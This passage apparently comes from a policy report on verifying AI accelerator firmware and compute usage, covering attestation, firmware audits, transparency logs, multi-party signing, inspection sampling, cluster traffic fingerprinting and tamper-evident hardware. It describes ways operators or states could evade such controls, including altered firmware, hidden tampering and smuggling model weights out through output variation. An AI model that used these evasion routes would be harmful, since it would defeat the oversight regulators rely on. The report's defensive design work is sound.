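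NVIDIA's current software isn't separated as cleanly. The GPU's management firmware ships with the driver, so a change made for performance could alter the hash of a file that also contained the counter. To avoid this, the counter would need its own file and its own record in the attestation report.

The counter would also have to observe the GPU's work directly. If it relied on the kernel driver, which would no longer need approval, its result would be determined by software that regulators no longer inspected. A manufacturer would probably have to put the counter on one of the GPU's own processors, where the driver could not interfere with it. This would require a design change, and perhaps a hardware change, but far fewer approvals afterwards.

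### What carries over to accelerators

The failures in these cases have fairly close equivalents on an accelerator.

| What went wrong | Could comparing hashes catch it? | Equivalent on an accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Old image file on the ExpressVote | Yes, and it did | An operator installs only part of an update |
| Tuning software in a car | Yes, unless the software returns the expected number | Altered firmware, which would also need the GPU's secret key to send a false report |
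| ES&S script with no trusted hashes | No, because the script made no comparison | A verifier that passes a GPU when it cannot find the manifest |
| Harris's laptop program | Only with a reader that Harris had not corrupted | An employee alters the regulator's verifier |
| Harris's keno predictions | No, because the game was unaltered | Leaked source code reveals a flaw in approved firmware |
| Volkswagen's defeat device | No, because the software was the approved version | A counter that recognises the regulator's test |

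Software was easier to check in the older cases because it was updated less often. Under the EAC's manual, a voting system goes back to its manufacturer if testing has gone on for more than 18 months without a report. A laboratory can spend months on a trusted build when the software is needed for an election on a known date. An accelerator driver that spent even six months in a laboratory would be several releases behind when it came out and would have known security flaws.

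In an emergency, the EAC can grant a waiver that lets a manufacturer modify a certified voting system for one federal election without the usual testing. The waiver expires 60 days after the election, and the manufacturer must report on how the modified system performed and submit the system for full certification. A similar expiry date could apply to security fixes that accelerator operators install before the regulator has reviewed them.

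Physical access has also helped regulators. A casino inspector can remove a chip and read it with a separate device, and a county official can carry a scanner's files to another computer. Nobody can do the same with an H100, because the secret key and some of the firmware are inside the chip, and much of the rest of the firmware is on the operator's disk. Checking 100,000 accelerators by hand at ten minutes each would also take more than 16,000 hours, and the operator might have to interrupt its training runs.

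Attestation is harder for altered software to fool than the older methods. If a voting machine's own software copies the files to the USB stick, altered software could copy the approved files instead and pass the check. To pass attestation, altered firmware on a GPU would also have to defeat the hardware that protects the signing key.

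## What could replace trust in a single signer?

US election officials get their hashes from an independent laboratory, but the hashes for AI accelerators come only from the manufacturer. A regulator could rely less on the manufacturer's signature if outsiders reviewed the firmware, rebuilt it from source code, recorded every manifest in a public log, or had to jointly approve each version.

### Independent review under S.A.F.E.

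In 2023, the Open Compute Project launched a programme of shared firmware audits, partly because cloud companies were paying separately to have the same devices checked. The project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (S.A.F.E., 2023) sets out the rules. A manufacturer picks a laboratory from an approved list, and the two agree on what to examine. The laboratory's experts read the firmware's source code, mostly by hand. After the manufacturer has fixed what it can, the laboratory checks the fixes and signs a short report for publication, which identifies the firmware version by its hash and lists the vulnerabilities with severity scores. A longer report usually stays confidential.

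Reviews come in three depths. The basic one covers the code and how the manufacturer builds it, the next adds the boundaries between the device's components, and the deepest adds physical attacks. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes a recent job for the security company NCC Group in which testers disturbed a device's main chip to get past secure boot. They quickly showed that such attacks were plausible. A regulator would want the deepest review for an accelerator's root of trust because the operator has physical access to the chip.

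The laboratory must also describe sensitive functions such as remote updates, debugging and remote control. This could reveal a hidden function that a hash check would miss. But under the framework, the laboratory mainly looks for weaknesses an attacker could exploit, not usage counters that undercount. A regulator would have to ask for a check of the counters to be added to the scope.

A S.A.F.E. report is not a certificate of safety. Kondziela and colleagues explain that the review has no pass or fail result and that the manufacturer decides whether to publish the report. The laboratory can refuse to issue the short report if the manufacturer withheld too much information. *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, a page by IOActive, one of the approved laboratories, tells clients they may delay publication or not publish at all. If no report is published, the review could have been bad, good but unpublished,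 or never done. A regulator could avoid this ambiguity by requiring the laboratory to send it every report directly.

It is unclear how many products S.A.F.E. covers. The Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* gives no total, though it lists GPUs and accelerators among the programme's intended devices. Known examples include a solid-state drive from SK hynix, according to StorageNewsletter's *Keysight Enables SK hynix to Achieve Top-Tier OCP S.A.F.E. Evaluation*, and boot firmware from AMI. No S.A.F.E. report on an AI accelerator seems to be public.

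AMI's test keys ended up in other manufacturers' finished products. A review of AMI's firmware might not have prevented this, because the computer makers were supposed to replace the keys later. Each maker's final firmware has its own hash, and a S.A.F.E. report covers only the version whose hash it contains.

The framework calls for a review of every production version, which would be a lot of work for software that changes as often as NVIDIA's. IOActive expects a follow-up release to need 75 to 90 per cent less code review than the first. If the first review took 100 working days, six follow-ups would take another 60 to 150 in total. From January 2027, the Open Compute Project will require AI-assisted review as well as human review, which may shorten the work.

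After such a review, the regulator still has to trust the laboratory, which the manufacturer chooses and pays. The rules forbid a laboratory from auditing a company that controls it, and the Open Compute Project can withdraw a laboratory's approval, for instance if it loses control of a signing key. The regulator also has to trust that the hash in the report belongs to the code the laboratory read. Unless the laboratory compiles the firmware itself, an insider at the manufacturer could alter the file between the review and the release.

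### Caliptra, OpenTitan and closed GPU firmware

If the source code is public, anyone can review it. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into a larger chip, such as a processor or a GPU. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project. CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that hosts it, says in its presentation *Caliptra* (2025) that both the circuit design and the firmware are public. The four founders settle major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, so no company can change the design alone. Google started OpenTitan, a separate open-source root of trust, with the non-profit company lowRISC.

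It is unclear which AI accelerators, if any, contained either design in 2026. The CHIPS Alliance (2026) listed several Caliptra sessions for an October conference, and the speakers included people from all four founding companies, but it named no accelerator that uses Caliptra. The H100 has NVIDIA's own security processor and identity key. Servers with Google's TPU v5p rely on a Google security chip called Titan, according to dotmagazine (2026). Titan is not the same as OpenTitan.

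A GPU with Caliptra could still run closed firmware. On NVIDIA's GPUs, the VBIOS, the security processor's firmware and the GPU System Processor's firmware remain largely closed. An open root of trust would give a regulator more reason to believe the hashes of those programs, but would not show what the programs do. The regulator would also have to trust that the manufacturer had built the published design into the chip faithfully. IOActive is approved to audit products for the Caliptra trademark, which provides some assurance of this.

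Work related to Caliptra could also reduce the manufacturer's power as endorser. The Open Compute Project's attestation specification already allows a device's owner to add its own certificate for the device's identity key. Engineers from Google and AMD have proposed a standard way for owners to certify new keys as well. The device generates a key pair and sends a signed request that links the new key to the device's existing identity and measured state. The owner then issues a certificate for that key.

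A regulator could use this procedure to certify each accelerator on delivery. Someone who later stole NVIDIA's certification key could not add nonexistent accelerators to the regulator's register. At enrolment, though, the regulator would still depend on NVIDIA's certificate to confirm that the chip was genuine. The procedure currently needs messages that each manufacturer defines for itself. Its designers hope to include it in version 1.5 of SPDM, the protocol that GPUs already use to report their measurements.

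### How a second party derives the reference value

With a reproducible build, a second party doesn't need the manufacturer to say which hash belongs to which source code. It would proceed as follows:

1. It obtains the source code, the exact version of the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code) and the build settings.
2. It compiles the firmware on its own computer.
3. It removes the manufacturer's signature from the released file, because it cannot recreate that signature without the private key. It then compares the rest of the file with its own.
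4. If the two are identical, it computes the hash in the same way as the chip and signs the result as a reference value.

An ordinary build often fails this test for trivial reasons. The compiler may insert the time or a folder name, or process files in a different order on each computer. Attestation requires an exact match, so the manufacturer has to remove these variations before anyone else can reproduce its build.

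A rebuild detects changes an insider makes to the file during the build, even if nobody has reviewed the code, but it does not detect changes to the source code itself.

A manufacturer could give its source code to the regulator's laboratory in confidence rather than publish it, as voting-machine companies do, although everyone else would then have to trust the laboratory. It could also start by disclosing the small programs that matter most to a regulator, such as the code that signs attestation reports.

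Both parties must still trust the compiler. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described in 1984 how an altered compiler could insert a hidden function into the programs it compiles, including later versions of itself, without leaving a trace in any source code. If the manufacturer and the second party both used such a compiler, their files would match even though both contained the hidden function. The second party can reduce this risk by rebuilding the compiler from source with an unrelated compiler, then using the rebuilt one to compile the firmware.

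The chip's boot code must also still be trusted, because every later measurement depends on it. Malicious boot code could load one program and report the hash of an approved one, which would match even a correctly derived reference value. Publishing the boot code's source helps reviewers find mistakes. Confirming that a finished chip contains that code is much harder, and might require specialists to take the chip apart.

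### How a transparency log works

A transparency log could expose a manufacturer that issued a special manifest for one operator. The log is a public list, and whoever runs it can add entries but cannot secretly remove them. The verifier accepts a manifest only if it comes with proof that it is in the log.

The proof relies on a tree of hashes. Suppose the log has four manifests, with hashes h1 to h4. The log's operator combines them in pairs until one value, the root, is left:

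left = H(h1 || h2)

right = H(h3 || h4)

root = H(left || right)

The operator signs the root and publishes it. To prove that manifest 3 is in the log, the operator gives the verifier h4 and the value of "left". The verifier hashes the manifest to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get "right", and combines "left" with "right". If the result equals the signed root, the manifest is in the log. This is called an inclusion proof.

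Inclusion proofs stay short as the log grows, because each extra hash doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. For a log with about a million entries, a proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash has 256 bits. A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order. Anyone who has kept an old root can therefore detect a deletion.

Suppose NVIDIA issued a normal manifest for driver 580.167.08 and a special one for a favoured operator. The operator's GPUs would pass verification only if the special manifest was also in the log. Anyone who searched for that driver would find two entries with different hashes and could ask NVIDIA to explain. If NVIDIA instead gave the special build its own version number, the log would show a version that no other customer had received.

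The log does not show whether a release is safe, and it cannot stop the manufacturer from issuing a bad one. It is useful only if someone reads the entries. Competitors, foreign regulators and security researchers all have reasons to read them, but a regulator should probably also pay someone to check every new entry.

A dishonest log operator could also keep two logs and show the special manifest only to the regulator's verifier. The two logs would have different roots, so regulators in two countries could detect this by comparing that one short value. Some log operators have independent "witnesses" sign each root for this reason. With enough witnesses, people can rely on the log without trusting its operator, as long as the witnesses are not all colluding with the operator.

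### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has used a log of this kind since 2024 for Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple promises that a user's device will send data only to servers that can prove they run "publicly listed software" (quoted in Willison 2024, a software developer's blog). Under terms reproduced by ComputerBase, Apple records the measurements of each production version in an append-only log and publishes the software, including the operating system, within 90 days of the log entry or once an update is available, whichever is sooner. Researchers can check the published files against the log, and Apple pays rewards for important findings.

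Outsiders can therefore see at once that a new version exists but may have to wait three months to examine it. That would be too long for an accelerator regulator, because by then a flawed driver could be out of use, and whoever altered a driver deliberately could have achieved their aim. The regulator could ask to receive each file on the day its entry appeared, even if the public had to wait.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets two further requirements that would suit an approved software stack. Apple's engineers must not be able to bypass the protections, even during an outage, and an attacker must be unable to single out particular users. For accelerators, a rule like the second would prevent the manufacturer from giving one operator firmware that nobody else has.

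Apple has since extended the service to Google Cloud servers with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, which makes it a much closer model for accelerators. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service. For components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires attestation from at least two roots of trust from independent companies. An attacker who stole one company's key could not produce a convincing report with that key alone.

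Apple also says it will publish all the binaries and that its transparency guarantees cover every component, starting with the firmware. If that includes the GPU's firmware, researchers will be able to examine the machine code, though probably not the source. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview.

Apple is still the only party that approves the software. The log would make it hard for Apple to approve a version secretly, but Apple could approve a harmful one openly and hope nobody noticed. The arrangement also works partly because users' devices refuse to send data to a server whose software isn't in the log. A regulator has no such data to withhold, so its verifier would have to treat unlisted software as a failed check.

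### SCITT and CoRIM

The IETF has been standardising the parts of such a system so that each manufacturer doesn't have to invent its own. Its SCITT project (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) defines a general log for signed statements about products. When a manufacturer, laboratory or regulator submits a statement, the log returns a signed receipt containing an inclusion proof. The main SCITT document was close to publication in late 2025.

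CoRIM, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, is a common format for reference values and endorsements. NVIDIA uses the sixth draft for four network products and warns that its files may change when the IETF finalises the standard. Because the seventh draft removed two outer labels from the format, one of NVIDIA's files had to be edited before a newer tool could read it, according to an IETF wiki page from April 2025.

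At that time, the IETF's wiki listed only one NVIDIA product with a CoRIM manifest, the ConnectX-7 network card. NVIDIA's GPU manifests used an older format. S.A.F.E. reports now use CoRIM, so a verifier that reads CoRIM could process a manufacturer's hashes and a laboratory's findings together. For GPUs, it would still need a converter or a change of format by NVIDIA.

Engineers at Microsoft and KonaSense have combined several of these ideas for the firmware of the small computer that manages a server. Each firmware package gets its own entry in a public log, as the CHIPS Alliance describes. The server measures the packages separately when it starts, and a verifier can check any one of them with an inclusion proof. If accelerator firmware worked this way, a manufacturer could update one package without changing the reference values of the others.

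### Requiring three signatures out of five

A log reveals a bad approval after it has happened. To prevent one, a regulator could require several organisations to sign each version. In a k-of-n scheme, n organisations hold keys and the verifier accepts a version once any k of them have signed it. With five signers, these might be the manufacturer, the regulator, a review laboratory, a foreign regulator and a certified third party like the one CSET proposes for chip tracking.

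Suppose that three of the five must sign, and that each signer has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, independently of the others. An attacker needs at least three compromised signers. The chance of that is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

or about 0.12 per cent. The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five signers are compromised, and the 10 is the number of ways to choose three signers from five. With a single signer the chance would be 5 per cent, about 43 times higher.

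Raising the number of required signatures makes a false approval less likely but makes a genuine update easier to block.

| Signatures required, out of five | Chance of a false approval | Refusals needed to block an update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 5 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4 |
| 3 | 0.12% | 3 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1 |

The top row shows that adding signers can weaken security. If any one of five signatures is enough, an attacker has five possible targets instead of one.

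These figures depend heavily on the signers being independent. If all five sign after checking only that the hash of the manufacturer's finished file matches the manifest, they will approve a file that an insider altered in the manufacturer's build, even if all five are honest. The table assumes that the build also has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised and that three signatures are required. It shows how much then depends on the signers who rebuild the firmware from source.

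| Signers who rebuild the firmware themselves | Chance of a false approval |
|---|---|
| All five | 0.12% |
| Three | 0.8% |
| None | 5.1% |

With no rebuilds, the five signatures are slightly worse than trusting the manufacturer's build alone, because an attacker can compromise either that build or three signers. In the middle row, two organisations sign an altered build without noticing, so the attacker has to compromise only one of the other three.

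Signers can share other weaknesses. Five organisations in one country could all receive the same secret order from its government. They might hire the same laboratory, or miss the same flaw because they rely on the same AI model to review the code. A regulator should therefore give priority to signers with different countries, tools and sources of income over a larger number of signers.

Any three of the five signers can block an update by refusing to sign or by being slow. If two are unavailable, one refusal is enough. Blocking an update is dangerous when it fixes a serious security flaw. One compromise would be to let two signatures approve a security fix for 30 days, after which it would need a third. During those 30 days, the chance of a false approval would be 2.3 per cent, even with independent signers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne,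 2025), a proposal for secure monitoring hardware, also allows different kinds of update to need approval from different parties.

The verifier could check the signatures with no change to the accelerators. But whoever ran the verifier could then ignore the rule, so the signers would need a way to check its results, perhaps by repeating a sample of its checks on the original reports.

### What a regulator could ask for now

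A regulator could start a log without NVIDIA's help. It could download every manifest from NVIDIA's public service, record them in the log and invite other countries' regulators to add the copies they receive. It could also set its own verifier to require three signatures, although most of the signers would have only NVIDIA's hashes to rely on.

Independent review requires the manufacturer to show its source code to a laboratory, but the laboratories and the procedure already exist. According to IOActive, since October 2025 Microsoft has required companies to get a S.A.F.E. audit at least every 12 months if they want it to sign certain software that runs when a PC or server starts. Those companies need Microsoft's signature, so they have a strong reason to comply. A regulator that approved accelerator firmware could set the same condition.

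The regulator could start from existing technical requirements. In January 2026, the Open Compute Project published S.O.L.I.D., a set of security requirements for data-centre devices. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, the requirements cover accelerators and call for protection against rollback, signatures that resist quantum computers, and measured firmware. S.A.F.E. laboratories now check devices against them. But S.O.L.I.D. calls for SPDM 1.5, and engineers were still proposing additions to that version in August 2026, so accelerators already in data centres may not meet the requirements.

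Other measures require the manufacturer to change its practices, either voluntarily or because a law compels it. Only NVIDIA can make its GPU firmware reproducible, hand over the build tools and promise to log each release before any customer receives it. NVIDIA may resist because the source code is valuable. It could begin with the code that measures the firmware and signs the reports, since that code presumably reveals less about how its GPUs achieve their speed.

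An open root of trust inside the accelerator, or a chip that itself requires three signatures before running new firmware, would probably need new silicon. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding security hardware to all the leading accelerator designs might take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI development for roughly another three to four years. On that estimate, even if manufacturers had started in 2026, accelerators without the new hardware might remain in use at the frontier until between 2029 and 2034.

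## Does the evidence hold when the operator or a rival state owns the hardware?

Vendors designed commercial attestation to protect cloud customers from the company that runs the machines. A regulator faces the reverse problem, because the party under inspection owns the hardware and can work on it in private for as long as it likes. A rival state would have the same access and far more money and expertise.

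### What vendors' threat models leave out

Gu and colleagues describe the attacks that NVIDIA's confidential computing should withstand, known as its threat model. An attacker may control the host's operating system and boot firmware, tamper with traffic between the CPU and the GPU, or remove the GPU from the server. The model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's packaging to probe the connections inside, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to ruin the chip.

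A cloud customer can accept the exclusion of physical attacks because a large cloud company has little reason to dismantle its own servers to spy on one customer, and it would lose many others if anyone found out. An operator hiding a forbidden training run has a stronger motive, and could afford to ruin some chips while learning how to alter the rest.

NVIDIA's documentation describes one arrangement for AI labs that run dedicated servers. In it, the infrastructure owner is untrusted, but the lab's administrators and host software are trusted. A regulator enforcing an approved-software rule would have to treat those administrators as possible attackers.

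### How vendors responded to research in 2025

In 2025, university researchers published attacks that undermined the attestation of widely used server processors when the attacker had physical access to the machine, according to Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*. The processor makers mostly answered that they had never promised their products would withstand such attacks.

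Intel (2025) said its memory encryption gives only limited protection against people with physical access, as it had stated in 2021. It did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, but it recommended an extra protection mode on newer processors that helps against some of the attacks. Intel kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), after the researchers extended their work to more recent processors. On the same day, AMD announced it planned no fixes because physical attacks were out of scope, as it had said in September about an earlier report.

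AMD has not always refused to fix flaws that require physical access. In December 2025 it released fixes for a different flaw of this kind. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* presents these fixes as an additional layer of defence. NVIDIA does not appear to have published a response to the research.

These answers are reasonable for products sold to cloud customers, but a regulator cannot expect a future update to remove the weakness. Intel advises anyone relying on attestation to understand how well the machine is physically protected, and says that owners can prove during attestation which machines they control. Such proof would reassure a customer whose job runs in a reputable company's guarded building, but a regulator would learn only that the machine belongs to the operator it is checking.

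### Firms, smugglers and states

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. Near-term mechanisms need engineering work but no fundamental research. Ansari rates remote attestation as near-term when it builds on commercial hardware, but as in need of research and development when it must resist states with physical access to the chips, a standard he calls governance grade. He based the ratings on his own reading of the literature, not a survey of experts, and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed.

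Ansari argues that whether something is "tamper-proof" depends on who is tampering with it, and that people too often treat it as a yes-or-no property. He distinguishes between commercial firms, well-resourced groups in lenient jurisdictions (a determined smuggling ring would be one), and states. The last column of the table applies his distinction to an approved-software rule.

| Adversary | Likely approach | What the hardware must achieve | Weight of a passing report |
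|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary firm | Exploit flaws in firmware or in the rules | Make cheating cost more than complying | Strong, if the firmware is up to date |
| Determined smuggler | Attack selected chips physically | Make cheating cost more than complying | Moderate, and only alongside inspections |
| State | Use specialist laboratories, or plant a weakness during design or manufacture | Make tampering leave evidence | Weak without independent evidence |

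Secure boot and signed firmware can in principle stop most of what an ordinary firm would try. Petrie and Aarne add that a firm trying to cheat would probably involve only a few trusted employees, since any of them might become a whistleblower, and this limits how many machines it could alter. But dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the company's emissions deception, so larger schemes are possible.

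A smuggler may not need to forge a report, since unregistered chips can just not report. Attestation is more useful against a smuggler who wants the chips to look as if they never left their approved owner.

A state could send hundreds of specialists, but Ansari doubts that even a state could alter thousands of chips one at a time. He considers a weakness inserted during design or manufacture more serious because it would affect every chip in the production run. Comparing those chips with each other would not reveal the weakness, since they would all have it.

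Ansari advises governments not to legislate as if mechanisms that still need research already existed. By his ratings, a country could soon require attestation from its own companies, but a treaty could not yet rely on it.

### Evidence of tampering instead of tamper-proof chips

For the same reason, Ansari argues that a treaty should aim for hardware that reveals tampering rather than hardware that prevents it. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency cannot switch off a country's reactors, but it compares accounts of declared material with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images, so a country that cheats has to keep all of them consistent.

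The comparison has limits, some of which Ansari points out. Unlike chips, nuclear material gives off radiation that border guards can detect. Late evidence may also be less useful for AI. If inspectors visit once a year, a 90-day training run could finish long before they find a broken seal, and the operator would already have the model.

Petrie and Aarne suggest using seals and round-the-clock cameras, as nuclear monitoring does. Data centres usually have cameras already. People have reportedly defeated some older seals, but defeating the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing would be much harder. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to data centres would take two to ten person-years.

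Maintenance would complicate any system of seals. Meta's Llama 3 training run on about 16,000 H100s had 466 interruptions in 54 days, more than eight a day, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected ones. Technicians would have to open some of the faulty servers, which would give a dishonest operator a regular excuse for broken seals. The regulator could require technicians to film each repair and reseal the server, then give recently opened servers a higher chance of inspection.

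### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors could not examine every accelerator in a large fleet, but a random sample can reveal a lot. If a fraction f of the chips break the rules and inspectors choose n chips at random, each chosen chip complies with probability 1 − f. All of them comply with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance that the sample contains at least one violation is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a violation rate of 1 per cent and a sample of 300 chips, this gives

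1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The inspectors therefore have a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. Finding rarer violations requires far larger samples, as the table shows for a fleet of 100,000.

| Chips in violation | Share of the fleet | Sample needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 59 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 299 |
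| 100 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 10 | 0.01% | About 26,000 |

Sampling therefore works well for catching a secret training run, which would need many accelerators, but is likely to miss a few altered chips.

The formula is correct only if inspectors recognise every violation they look at. If they missed half, a sample of 300 would have only a 78 per cent chance of revealing any violation when 1 per cent of chips were in violation. Skilled tampering could be hard to see, so the regulator might send a few chips to a laboratory that can take them apart.

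An operator could also hide tampering by claiming that altered chips are missing. Petrie and Aarne expect a firm to tamper only with as many devices as it could plausibly report as lost or unavailable. At a violation rate of 1 per cent, a sample of 300 contains three altered chips on average, so an operator could often hide all the tampering in the sample by failing to produce three chips. The regulator should choose the chips itself from its own register, give little notice, and treat an unexplained absence as a failed inspection.

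### Recognising a GPU without its key

Attestation and location checks both fail if someone extracts a GPU's secret key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising the GPU by its physical characteristics instead. Their proof of concept re-identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests.

That result is promising, but identifying a GPU from a large register is harder. Suppose two different GPUs had a one-in-10,000 chance of having matching fingerprints. Checking a GPU against one record would rarely produce a false match, but searching 100,000 records for an unknown GPU would produce about ten. A regulator would also need to know whether fingerprints change as chips age or after repairs.

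A fingerprint identifies a chip but not its software. Under an approved-software rule, regulators would mainly use it to confirm that the GPU in the server is the one whose report they received. Inspectors could record fingerprints on delivery and measure them again with their own equipment during a visit.

### Checking a cluster's traffic

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a check that needs no key inside the accelerator. The proposal, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, would place a device on every data link between a computing cluster and the outside world. It would work as follows:

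1. The device overwrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, and sends packets out on a fixed schedule so that their timing cannot carry one either.
2. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the original data.
3. The verifier later picks some hashes and asks for the data behind them.
4. A secure facility confirms that the data match the hashes, then reruns the declared work to see whether it produces the same outputs. The verifier learns the result without seeing the data.

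Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplies. Passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, give each side its own copy of the signal. The operator can confirm that only hashes leave the site, and the verifier can confirm that the operator has not changed them. When the device needs a random number, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines them so that neither side controls the result.

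Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the team's time. The complete system still needs testing. It also depends on physical monitoring of the site, because a single hidden cable or radio link would bypass it.

The device would not stop undeclared computation inside the cluster. It would make the results hard to get out, although an operator could still hide information in the small random variations of a language model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues put this at about 0.1 bits per token (a token is a short piece of text). In the worst case they consider, 200,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens a second:

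200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

At that rate, an operator could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making the model's outputs exactly reproducible would close most of this gap, and researchers have made progress on that.

A regulator could use traffic records to check what the approved monitoring software reports, though not to determine which firmware a GPU ran. If the software reported ordinary customer requests and the operator could not produce matching data, the regulator would have evidence of a problem even if every attestation report had passed.

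### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A more ambitious plan is to add new security hardware to the accelerator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls this hardware a flexHEG. It consists of a "guarantee processor" that observes the accelerator and an enclosure that protects both from tampering.

The guarantee processor would sit between the accelerator and everything else, where it could read all the data and instructions going in and out. It would locally check claims about the accelerator's work and sign the result. A developer could then prove that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation without revealing how the model was built.

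When accelerators exchange results, a single running total can count the same operations twice. In an example from Petrie and Aarne, one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. If each message carried only a running total, the first accelerator would add the returning 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. Each guarantee processor therefore keeps a separate count for every accelerator that contributed and passes on the whole list. For a million accelerators, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data that accelerators already exchange.

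A developer might also split a large training run into smaller ones and reload each result as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest delaying an accelerator's use of unexplained data. They estimate that with a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ operations would take at least 30 months.

With this design, a regulator enforcing an approved-software rule would focus on the guarantee processor's firmware rather than the accelerator's. That firmware could be small and open, and it would not have to change with every driver release. European rules require a similar separation between a fuel pump's measuring software and the advertisements it displays.

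If the aim is only to verify past use, the device's enclosure must show whether anyone has tampered with it. If the regulator also wants to guarantee future behaviour, the enclosure must respond to a break-in. Sensors would detect the breach and wipe the secret keys, so the device could no longer sign claims. The enclosure could also permanently disable the accelerator, for example by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep the disabling circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

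Such an enclosure is difficult to build because one accelerator can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid has to carry out. A large enclosure around many accelerators would be easier to add to existing servers. But it would need opening more often for repairs, and a single breach would expose every accelerator inside.

The makers could configure the device to let anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states set and update its rules. Updates could require approval from k of n parties, with more approvals needed to replace all the software than to make a small change to a limit. The guarantee processor could also block the accelerator unless the operator installed an update at regular intervals, such as every three months. A shorter interval would bring new rules into force sooner but would mean more work for operators.

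The device could verify compliance without enforcing any rules. The owner could then run any program but could not obtain a false signed claim of compliance. Petrie and colleagues argue that this version would give states no new coercive power.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is technically feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though they cannot say what an attack would cost per device. When they wrote, only four products had the top rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for protecting cryptographic equipment, and none of them was an AI accelerator.

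David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the original idea of a device that would enforce agreed rules automatically and report nothing to any authority. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, concluded that early versions could not achieve this. A chip cannot detect malicious intent, and nobody can yet define a "safe" model precisely enough for a chip to check. It would also be unwise to rely on a new device without inspections. Inspections require a register of owners and locations, which would remove some of the promised privacy.

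Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for major data-centre construction, but that now looks very unlikely. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had manufactured the design or tested it against physical attacks, though Petrie and Aarne mention an early prototype that measures power use. A more modest first version could use seals, cameras and a modified network card instead of a purpose-built processor.

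### China's questions about the H20

All these designs assume that the operator will accept the monitoring hardware. China's dispute with NVIDIA shows why a state might refuse it. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip and submit documents about them. The agency cited calls by US lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips, the idea behind the Chip Security Act.

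NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control. A few days later, it published its blog post rejecting kill switches. In August, news outlets reported that Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20, particularly for government work. The regulator does not appear to have published evidence of a backdoor.

China may also have had commercial motives, since it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. But outsiders could not easily test the accusation or the denial because most of the firmware was closed. Attestation would not have settled the matter, since it cannot reveal a backdoor in official firmware.

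### Why a state might reject firmware signed abroad

Monitoring firmware signed by a foreign country might report more than a treaty allowed. Petrie and Aarne also warn of sabotage, either as a sudden shutdown or as small errors that slow AI development. They compare sabotage through small errors to Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment.

Compulsory updates would increase the risk. Chinese experts might examine the first version thoroughly and find nothing wrong, but the next version could arrive three months later with a deadline for installing it. If they refused it, their accelerators might stop working.

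Ansari sees remote shutdown as a political problem that better engineering alone cannot solve. The capability would concentrate power in the few countries that produce advanced chips, above all the United States, and importing countries would resist. If the positions were reversed, the United States would be unlikely to let Huawei sign the firmware in American data centres, or to accept attestation reports from Huawei accelerators on the company's word.

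### Could both sides trust a jointly inspected design?

Petrie and colleagues reply that neither side should have to rely on the other's signature. The states could share the design documents and source code of the monitoring hardware, and each side's experts could question every design decision. They would then take apart random samples of the finished chips to check them against the design. Both sides would also watch the chip factories. Any update would need approval from several states.

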